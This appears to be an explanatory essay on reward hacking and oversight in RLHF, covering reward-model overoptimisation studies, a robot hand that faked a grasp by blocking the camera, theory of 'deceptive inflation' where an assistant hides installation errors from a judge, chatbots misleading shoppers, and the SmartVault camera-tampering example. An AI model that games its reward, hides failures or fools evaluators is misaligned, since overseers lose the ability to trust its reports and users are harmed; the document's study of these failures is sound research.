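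Suppose developers train the recogniser on photographs of smiles, frowns, cats and boats. Years later the machine is powerful enough to make molecule-sized smiley faces, which were not in any of the photographs. A rule that counts them as smiles fits the photographs as well as one that doesn't, and many other rules are possible. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels can take 2^65,536 forms, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort those images into smiles and non-smiles.

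People reject the tiny faces immediately because, Yudkowsky argues, they know what they want the machine to do. Someone sorting paintings might say that the Mona Lisa is obviously smiling, even though she is only paint. So what people count as a smile depends on their purposes, including some that never came up when they labelled the photographs. A network can't learn a distinction from labels if the distinction never affected them.

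Testing might not reveal the problem. Yudkowsky retells a story, which he could never trace to a source, about a network that the US Army wanted to use to find camouflaged tanks. The researchers trained it on 100 photographs, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. But the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. In both sets of photographs, the tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forests on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

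In his last step, he grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser, one that picks out exactly the human expressions Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and make copies of them.

### Hibbard's replies

In an email replying to Yudkowsky's draft, Hibbard (2006) complained that the army story was about somebody else's network. He also argued that anyone able to build a super-intelligence could build a recogniser more accurate than people, which would not be fooled by pictures that people easily see through.

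Hibbard had also changed the proposal by then. In his 2004 version, the machine never stops learning to recognise people and their happiness, and agreement from the people it currently recognises reinforces that learning. A separate process learns how to behave, with the resulting measure of happiness as its reward. He thought this safer than a fixed recogniser because the world would keep changing, especially once intelligent machines were changing it.

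Yudkowsky answered that the machine would then mass-produce whatever it classified as programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The revision is partly circular, because the recogniser determines who counts as a person, and those people are supposed to correct it. If it starts classifying the wrong things as people, the corrections will come from those things too.

### What survives a good recogniser

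Hibbard was right that the smiley-face example assumes a crude recogniser. Current vision models can easily tell a drawing of a smiley from a person's face. The tank story depends on badly chosen photographs. The enormous number of possible rules means that a network could learn the wrong one, but not that it probably will.

However, a recogniser can be more accurate than people on ordinary photographs and still make rare mistakes. A machine seeking the highest score will search for those mistakes, so the recogniser has to be right about even the strangest things the machine can find or make. This requirement is much stricter than the one in Hibbard's reply.

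The argument about permanent smiles holds even for a perfect recogniser, because the smiles are real even though the happiness is missing. Mistaking a molecular smiley for a happy person is an imitation error, since no person would make that mistake. If people would also judge someone with a forced smile to be happy, the mistake is a report error, and a more accurate imitator would reproduce it. Hibbard's proposal is harder to cheat than Yudkowsky's version of it, because the machine would have to fake voices and body language as well as smiles. But a drug that made miserable people act cheerfully would produce all three.

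Leo Gao's essay *Some thoughts on human abstractions* makes the same point about trees. People use some procedure to decide whether they are looking at a tree, and a good enough fake can fool them. Training a network to predict what people say pushes it to learn that procedure, mistakes included, but pushes it much less to learn what is actually a tree. Gao's main hope is that the concept of a real tree is also useful for the network's other predictions, in which case the network might learn it easily.

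### Why searching for high scores finds mistakes

Selecting the highest score favours overrated cases even when the reward model is right on average. Suppose a language model writes 100 replies whose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors are independent of quality, average zero and have the same standard deviation. On average, the reply with the highest score has a true quality about 1.8 above the mean and is overrated by about 1.8, so half of its apparent advantage comes from the reward model's error.

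This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." With errors like these, searching harder still finds better replies, but their quality rises less than their scores.

True quality can fall only if some bad replies get very high scores. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. If you pick the highest-scoring of ten replies, the chance of picking nonsense is 1%. With 1,000 replies the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. A test on 100 random replies would miss the problem nine times out of ten.

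Such mistakes tend to lie far from the training data, because training corrects errors on the replies it includes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the example of answer length in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may give higher scores to any longer answer, even one far too long to be useful. Gao and his colleagues had seen models produce overlong answers in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

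### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how true quality changes as a model learns to score higher. This would have taken a huge number of human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights, which they called the gold model, in place of a human and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, to imitate its choices.

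They then used the small reward models to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF, or by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The researchers checked the results of both methods with the gold model.

They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the search had moved the responses from those of the starting model. For each response from the new model, the calculation uses the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of this ratio over many responses. It is 0 if the two models are identical and 4 if responses are typically about 55 times as likely under the new one. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance d in the formulas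 is the square root of the KL divergence.

The gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the average gold score, on a scale where the starting model gets 0 and one unit is a standard deviation of gold scores. The coefficient α sets the initial rise, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n sampling gives the following results.

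| Responses to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), which is 2 here, and falls to zero at twice that distance. Choosing from 147 responses is better than choosing from 60,000, although the reward model gives the winner of the 60,000 a higher score. The last row is an extrapolation, because Gao and colleagues didn't test beyond n = 60,000. They chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

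The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Distances under the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to get the same improvement.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered surprisingly little. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a model with 6 billion weights as for one with 1.2 billion. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model worked about as well as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that model,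 though Gao and colleagues caution that other settings might give a different result.

They attribute most of the fall to unfamiliar responses. Independent random errors like those in the example with 100 replies can't explain it, because with such errors alone, true quality would keep rising with the score. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the experiment didn't trace the fall to particular responses.

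The problem also arises without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

### Does it still happen?

Reward models have improved a lot since 2022, but the same rise and fall still appears. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give medical answers, using another language model to mark each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from a different company marked the trained model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger model's marks peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the original judge's marks kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger model's marks fell by more than 21 points from their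 peak.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more data helps. They derived a limit on the possible improvement that grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that developers allow. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by only about 40%. And if K is already larger than log M, raising it further adds nothing to the limit and risks overoptimisation.

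They tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion weights and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. A curve based on the square root of M fitted well, and far better than one proportional to M, though log M did about as well for the smallest reward models. So more comparisons keep helping, but each further improvement takes many times more of them.

### How reward models handle unfamiliar cases

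Tests on unfamiliar data give mixed results. In one experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a reward model trained on mathematics picked the better answer 97.9% of the time on familiar data, 91.8% when the researchers changed the wording, but only 56.3% when they changed the subject, where guessing would give about 50%.

Reward models can fail when only the wording changes. The best ones score 95% or more on a standard test called RewardBench. *reWordBench* (2025) altered the test's text in ways that shouldn't change which answer is better, and the best models did much worse, in many cases worse than chance. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores made them more robust.

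*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, with about 70% of its prompts taken from real conversations that no earlier test had used. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. The top model still averaged 84.1%, but only 66.3% on instructions such as "Answer without the letter u".

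A reward model's good test score also doesn't guarantee that it will train a language model well. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model can do much worse in RLHF if it was built from a different family of models than the language model it trains. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a similar gap in creative writing. They trained judges to imitate a larger gold model's choices between stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and others gave only an answer. The judges that reasoned agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons the gold model gave higher ratings to writers trained with the answer-only judges.

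One reasoning judge agreed with the gold model 83.2% of the time after training, up from 60.0% before. The writer trained with it reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At the same point, a writer trained with the original, less accurate judge had a rating of 542. (The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning may not be to blame for the gap between them.)

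### Mistakes close to home

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) complicates the idea that the damaging mistakes lie far from familiar data. It describes a simulated robot trained to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a network that estimates from images of an attempt whether the robot succeeded. Robometer is a modern counterpart of Hibbard's recogniser, but it assesses success instead of happiness.

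| Reward used for training | Change in success | Change in opening the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Simulator's record of success | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Developers who watched only the success rate would have thought the training was going well. Robometer's accuracy would also have reassured them, since given one success and one failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But this dropped to 54% when the failure was opening the wrong drawer. The problem didn't show in the overall figure because most other failures involved little progress and were easy to spot.

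The robot had already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before this training, so it didn't have to discover a new behaviour. According to Luo and colleagues, the rate rose because training makes an outcome more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Opening the wrong drawer only has to score higher than the feeble attempts that make up most failures, not higher than success.

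They applied the rule to a different task, stacking a particular cube, and predicted that training would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements of the cubes. Training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase them in the other two. On a physical robot, training with Robometer raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer from 8.3% to 24.2%. So the cases a reward model overrates can be common, and developers can sometimes find them before training by checking how the reward model scores the starting model's failures.

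### Fresh labels, ensembles and other remedies

The most direct remedy is to collect new labels as the language model changes, which resembles Hibbard's 2004 revision. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the gold score. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up. Going from two rounds to four would then help only as much as going from one to two.

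Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of RLHF. After the first, the gold score collapsed below zero when the language model moved far enough from its starting point, but in later rounds it stayed above zero. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training on the labels from all rounds together worked best. Restarting the language model from its original version each round also helped, because models that had learned to exploit a reward model often failed to recover. The models were small (the reward models had at most 160 million weights), so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

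An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they don't all overrate the same response. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from different rounds did little better than using the latest one. With the larger reward models, ensembles came close to matching the results of training on all the labels. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce exploitation of reward models but don't eliminate it, as you would expect if the models share some mistakes.

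Other methods make the score harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues randomly left out some of the marking criteria at each step, so that the language model couldn't rely on satisfying any one of them with a stock phrase. With about half the criteria left out, the stronger judge's average mark late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The marks still fell after their peak, but by less than when all the criteria were used.

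Luo and colleagues fixed a more specific problem, which was that Robometer counted opening the wrong drawer as progress. They redrew the images of each attempt with every object the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, then had Robometer score them again. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. The fix needed no new labels, but the researchers had to know what kind of mistake to remove.

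### A stand-in human who is always right

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, the gold model's score is correct by definition. The report error is zero everywhere, so the fall in the gold score comes entirely from imitation error. A small reward model that copied the gold model perfectly would show no overoptimisation, however bad the gold model's judgement was.

Real people misjudge responses, sometimes because they can't see everything that matters and sometimes because a response misleads them. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out the overoptimisation these errors cause. Their curves therefore probably understate the problem. If the gold model had been an imperfect judge of the true quality of responses, a search for high scores would have found its mistakes too.

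The later experiments with gold models have the same limitation. Raychev and colleagues used one that had learned from votes on Reddit stories and matched the votes on new pairs 79% of the time. Nobody checked whether readers would have agreed with its scores for the stories the trained models wrote. The drawer experiment avoids this problem because the simulator records which drawer opened, regardless of what a judge would have thought from the images.

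## A simulated robot hand and judges who see only part of the scene

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's judgements of short videos to train a simulated robot hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Unlike in the experiments with gold models, the judges themselves were wrong.

### How the hand learned to fake a grasp

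*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the method, an early form of RLHF. It trains the reward model at the same time as the policy, the network that controls the robot. The robot starts by moving at random. A person watches two clips of it, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls it a tie, or skips the pair if they can't compare them. The reward model scores each moment of a clip and predicts that people will prefer the clip with the higher total. These steps run continuously, so people keep judging recent behaviour.

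Contractors typically answered in three to five seconds. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. The researchers also spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, and the backflip it produced was less elegant.

Grasping was harder to judge. In a video from a single camera, a hand in front of an object can look much like a hand around it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the robot tricked the evaluators by putting its hand in front of the object instead of grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate.

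People gave high ratings to clips in which the hand covered the object, and the reward model learned to predict those ratings, as it was trained to do. So the report error was large even though the imitation error was small.

The usual remedy for a reward model that goes wrong on new behaviour is to collect fresh labels, which this method already did. Fresh labels do help with some failures. When Christiano and colleagues instead gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. But fresh labels would have reinforced the fake grasp, because the judges would have rated each new clip of it highly.

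Giving the reward model the exact positions of the hand and the object wouldn't have helped. It would have learned to reward positions that look like a grasp from the camera, since people rated those highly. The white lines worked because they changed what people reported.

### What RLHF learns from a partial view

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) developed a mathematical theory of this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Let s be the full sequence of states in one attempt at a task, including everything the judge can't see. The return G(s) is the sum of the rewards for those states, and it measures how good the attempt really is. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and its true value J(π) is the average return of its attempts.

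The judge sees only an observation O(s) of the sequence s, such as a video or a log. From an observation o, the judge forms a belief B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence that might have produced it. The judge estimates the return as the average of G over these sequences, weighted by their probabilities. Comparisons between two observations again follow the Bradley–Terry model. The judge picks the first with probability σ(β × (the first estimate minus the second)), where β measures how consistently the judge picks the observation with the higher estimate.

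Standard RLHF assumes that the judge saw everything. With unlimited comparisons it therefore learns, up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best,

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) G(s′),

where the sum runs over all sequences s′. Any two attempts that look the same to the judge get the same G_obs, however different they really are. Training then picks the policy with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs(π).

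In the terms used earlier, G is the target quantity and G_obs is the human report. The theory assumes that the reward model reproduces the reports perfectly, so every failure comes from errors in the reports. It also makes the optimistic assumption that the judge knows exactly what each outcome is worth and is uncertain only about which one occurred.

### An installation with a hidden error

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an AI assistant that installs software. Here is a simpler version with made-up numbers. The judge sees a log that records only errors. A successful installation is worth 5, and a failure with an error message is worth −1. The assistant can also add an instruction that discards error messages. A failure hidden this way is worth −2, because the user finds out later and has no message to help fix it.

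Success and hidden failure both leave an empty log. A judge who thinks 80% of empty logs come from successes gives an empty log an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−2) = 3.6, and so prefers a hidden failure to a visible one. The judge will prefer the empty log unless they think the chance of success is below one in seven.

Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. The assistant could show errors, hide them, or print a full log that also proves success. Having to read the full log of a successful installation reduces its value to the user by 1, to 4.

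| Policy | True value J | Apparent value J_obs | Average overestimate | Average underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hide errors | 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Print a full log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Showing errors is the best policy, but it looks like the worst, so RLHF would train the assistant to hide them. If the assistant couldn't hide them, RLHF would train it to print full logs that the user would rather not read.

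### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues call these failures overestimation error and underestimation error. For a single attempt, the overestimation error is G_obs − G and the underestimation error is G − G_obs, with any negative value set to zero. E⁺(π) and E⁻(π) are their averages under a policy π, as in the last two columns of the table.

A policy shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference policy, if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, meaning that the judge overestimates it more and it looks better. Hiding errors is an example. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

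A policy shows overjustification relative to another policy if it has both a lower E⁻, meaning the judge underestimates it less, and a lower J, meaning it actually performs worse. Printing full logs is an example. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends an hour going through last week's work with an adviser, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan what to do next.

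The main theorem applies when each state always produces the same observation, the judge chooses as described above, and RLHF has unlimited comparisons but incorrectly models the judge as seeing everything. Let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs, and let π_obs be one that maximises J_obs but not J. Then, compared with π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

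The proof is short. On any single attempt, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error equals G_obs − G. Averaging over attempts gives

E⁺(π) − E⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

Since π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J than π*, the right-hand side is larger for π_obs. The left-hand side must be larger too, which requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

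The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. It establishes the form any failure must take, but not whether RLHF will fail or how badly. A policy can look better than it is and still be the best one available. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem as a bound: the inferior policy must gain at least as much from errors in evaluation as it loses in true value. In the example, hiding errors gains 2.8 from evaluation errors and loses 0.5 in true value.

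### Trusting judges and suspicious judges

A suspicious judge does not always solve the problem. In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, the judge's suspicion stops the assistant from hiding errors but causes overjustification.

The assistant installs graphics drivers, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics chips. Success with CUDA adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant either hid a failure or never tried.

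When installing CUDA works half the time, the assistant should try it and show any errors. RLHF trains it to hide them unless the judge thinks the probability that silence means a hidden failure is above 5/6.

When CUDA installs only 10% of the time, the assistant should install the drivers and stop. But a judge who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure would value stopping there at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. That is worse than trying openly, which the judge correctly values at −2.5. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show that it isn't hiding a failure. With a more trusting judge, RLHF trains it to make the same attempt and hide the error. Lang and colleagues show that if the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy.

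Judges can't always avoid this problem by choosing differently, either. Suppose action C usually has the best outcome but occasionally slips and has the same outcome as action A. Action B never slips, and its outcome is worse than C's usual one but looks identical to it. RLHF never selects C, whatever the judges do. If they favour the look that B and C share, it selects B, which produces that look every time, and if they favour the look of A, it selects A.

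### When developers know what the judge believes

The problem arises partly because standard RLHF interprets the feedback incorrectly. If the developer knew exactly what the judge saw and believed, they could infer the expected value of each observation from the judge's choices, then try to work backwards to G.

In the first installation example, let S be the value of success and H the value of a hidden failure, with the value of a visible failure fixed at −1. The judge's choices show that 0.8S + 0.2H = 3.6, but many pairs of values for S and H satisfy this equation.

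| Success (S) | Hidden failure (H) | Expected value of an empty log |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 |

The first row is correct. An assistant trained on the last row would do best by making the installation fail silently. More feedback from this judge about these logs could not rule out the last row.

Lang and colleagues describe this in general with linear algebra. Think of B as a matrix with one row of beliefs for each observation, so that B·G lists the judge's expected values. Adding some G′ to the true return leaves all the feedback unchanged if B·G′ = 0. In the table, going from the first row to the second subtracts 1 from success and adds 4 to hidden failure, and 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. G′ must also be a return that some assignment of rewards to states could produce. The set of all such G′ is the ambiguity,

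ker B ∩ im Γ,

where Γ is the matrix that turns rewards for states into returns for sequences. The feedback determines G up to a constant exactly when this set contains nothing but zero.

The ambiguity can disappear even if the judge never knowingly sees a hidden failure. Suppose the log also records how long the command ran, and the judge thinks an empty log after a short run means success only 50% of the time. The judge's expected value is then 1.5, which gives a second equation, 0.5S + 0.5H = 1.5. Only S = 5 and H = −2 satisfy both equations. The developer has learned how bad a hidden failure is from how the judge's ratings change with their confidence.

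If more than one return function still fits the feedback, modelling the judge's beliefs can do harm. Lang and colleagues give an example in which some of those functions lead to worse policies than standard RLHF would.

### Small experiments and a robustness result

Lang and colleagues tested this on the CUDA task and on a similar task in which the assistant installs Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation shows no message, so the absence of a message could mean that it worked or that the assistant never tried. They simulated the judge and learned a reward for each state from the judge's exact choice probabilities. They then calculated the best policy for those rewards, once with standard RLHF and once with a version that modelled the judge's beliefs.

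| Task and chance of success | What the judge thinks silence means | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries openly | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% installed | Doesn't try | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% installed | Prints a full log | Installs quietly (best) |

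Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the judges' beliefs found it in three cases out of four. The one failure came from ambiguity. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the feedback determines only the average value of the two. A reward function can therefore fit the feedback while putting a huge value on succeeding with messages switched off. The same ambiguity exists in the second row, and Lang and colleagues attribute that success to luck. The NumPy task has no ambiguity, because the value of stopping early can be worked out from other logs, which leaves only one possible value for a quiet installation.

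These problems have only a handful of states and involve no real people. They confirm the theory's calculations but don't measure how often RLHF on language models fails in these ways.

Developers will never know a judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. If the beliefs are off by at most ρ, and ρ is small enough, the error in G is at most the product of ρ, the size of G, and a factor that depends on B.

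That factor can be very large. The judge thinks the two logs mean success 80% and 50% of the time. If the developer assumes 79% instead of 80%, the inferred values are about 5.1 for success and −2.1 for hidden failure, close to the true values. But if the judge's actual figures were 80% and 78%, the same one-point mistake would give about 6.5 and −7.5, and the inferred gap between success and hidden failure would be 14 instead of 7. The method needs judges whose beliefs differ clearly between observations and developers who measure those beliefs well.

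### Modelling beliefs about features

People watching a robot don't hold a probability for every possible sequence of states, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes their beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball. The return is a weighted sum of the features that are present, and the judge's rating uses the same weights for the features the judge believes are present. If a judge highly rates a hand in front of a ball, and the developer knows the judge thought the hand was holding it, the developer can treat the rating as praise for holding the ball.

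In one of their examples, a code reviewer rates a program 2 without noticing that it has a security vulnerability. If the reviewer never notices a vulnerability in any program, the ratings are consistent with any value for vulnerabilities, even a positive one. But suppose the reviewer spots a vulnerability in another program that is otherwise just as good, and rates it −3. The difference shows that a vulnerability is worth −5 to the reviewer. The developer can then correct the first program's rating from 2 to −3, even though the reviewer still hasn't noticed its vulnerability.

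In general, the ambiguity disappears if adding and subtracting the combinations of features that judges believe they see can produce every combination that could really occur. Judges can be wrong about many individual cases, as long as they sometimes recognise each feature that matters.

However, this correction requires the developer to know that the first program contains a vulnerability, which the reviewer missed. Modelling people's beliefs reveals which features they value, but someone or something still has to detect those features in cases that people misjudge.

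Lang and Forré hope that large pretrained models can help. They prove that the developer can use a larger set of features than the judge's exact list, as long as the set can express both the true returns and the judge's ratings, and no ambiguity remains. The internal representations of a pretrained model might provide such a set, since interpretability researchers have found that simple linear maps can extract many human concepts from them. The proposal hasn't been tested in experiments, and it would work only if the model represents both what really happened and what the judge thinks happened.

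Other researchers have tried to measure false beliefs directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces "belief misalignment", which measures how far a listener's beliefs about each relevant feature are from the truth after the listener hears a speaker. This measure works when researchers can list the features and know the true answers. Li and colleagues object that belief models specified by hand don't transfer to open-ended tasks, where nobody can list the features in advance.

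### More cameras and better-informed judges

The simplest alternative to modelling a judge's mistakes is to show the judge more. If judges see everything that matters and understand it, G_obs equals G and the problem disappears. A second camera beside the robot would have exposed the fake grasp, just as the white lines did. But training would then favour whatever looked like a grasp from both cameras. Faking a grasp from two angles is probably harder, and for a simple hand the easiest way to look right from both may be to grasp the object. With a more capable system and a more complicated task, it's much less clear that doing the task is the easiest way to look successful.

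Occasional inspections may not be enough to discourage hidden failures. If investigators fully examined a random share of the empty logs that the earlier judge values at 3.6, a hidden failure would score −2 when they found it and 3.6 otherwise. If the judge's trust in the remaining logs didn't change, investigators would have to check more than 82% of empty logs before hidden failures scored worse on average than visible ones. Heavier penalties for hiding would lower this figure, as would more suspicious judges, but suspicion can cause overjustification.

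Judges can also wait to see the outcome of advice before rating it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers who couldn't see all of a product's features. A language model played the shopper and rated the advice, either straight after the conversation or after it was shown a simulated outcome, such as whether the television it bought had the resolution it needed. The outcome didn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim could no longer improve the later rating by raising the shopper's expectations.

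Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service from 1 to 5. A purchase that failed to meet the shopper's requirement had a utility of −1, buying nothing had 0, and a suitable purchase had up to 1, depending on its price.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
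| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally happy with both chatbots, although one left them worse off on average than buying nothing. This is good evidence that better-informed feedback can fix a problem that doesn't show up in immediate ratings. But shopping is a favourable case, because a shopper soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution. Waiting for the outcome doesn't help with harms that nobody ever notices, or that appear years after the training has finished.

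A judge can also use information about how the assistant behaves in general. A judge who knows that the assistant always shows errors can be certain that an empty log means success, and one who knows that it always hides them can give success a 50% chance. These judges would correctly value the two policies at 2.0 and 1.5. Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs always equals J for a judge who knows the policy and reasons perfectly.

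Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) prove in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* that someone who knows an assistant's policy can keep well-calibrated beliefs even when the assistant interferes with what they observe. The interference makes them less certain, but not systematically wrong. If training keeps changing the policy, they also need to know the rule by which it changes. Nobody knows these things about a large neural network.

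Emmons and colleagues also prove that even an assistant that shares a person's goals perfectly can sometimes do best by reducing what the person observes. For example, if people make more mistakes when they have complete information, leaving some of it out can lead to better decisions. So a developer who catches an assistant withholding information can't conclude from that alone that its goals are bad.

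Judges may not have time to read the whole record, so Li and colleagues train a second model to read it and point out deception. A third model checks the second model's accusations. Their guarantee holds only if the checker's errors are small enough, so this approach shifts the problem to checking specific accusations against the record, which may be easier.

Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on full observations, which are harder to obtain, with many easier ones based on partial observations. They also suggest letting judges ask the policy about whatever they can't see. That would help only if the policy's answers described what it represents about the world, and not just what the judge would believe. The SmartVault, a thought experiment about a vault whose cameras a thief can fool, illustrates the same difficulty.

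## The guarded diamond: two ways of answering human questions

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) look for a way to train a network to report what it represents about the world, including things that people can't see. They wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, and used the SmartVault as their central example.

### A vault run by prediction

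The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop very sophisticated robberies. The diamond's owner can watch video from a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does it. A network called the predictor takes what the camera has shown so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate predicted videos, and another network learns to imitate the ratings. A search program then compares many sequences of actions and carries out the one whose predicted video scores highest.

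Some of these sequences are far too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or place a screen in front of the camera to show the diamond still there. The predicted video would look perfect and get a top rating, much like the robot hand that only seemed to hold the object. More cameras would make such tricks harder, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to guard against plans that the vault's own search had found.

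The proposed alternative is to add a reporter, a network attached to the predictor that reads its internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The predictor must represent a screen in some way to predict what a camera behind it will record. If the reporter revealed that the screen was there, the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the trick worked.

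People can't reliably label scenes that fool them. The obvious approach is to train the reporter on scenes where a weak AI system runs the vault, so that any tampering is easy to spot and people are sure of every answer. Developers then hope that the reporter also answers correctly when people can't tell what happened.

### Two models of the same vault

To see whether this would work, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows, in which the probabilities for each variable depend on the variables that point to it. Anyone who knows the values of some variables can use the net to calculate probabilities for the others. Real networks are messier, but the researchers argue that a method that works on them should have no special reason to fail on a simple Bayes net.

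A person's net has variables such as whether the diamond is in the vault and whether the camera works. The predictor's net may have neither, and might instead have a variable for what is at each point in the room.

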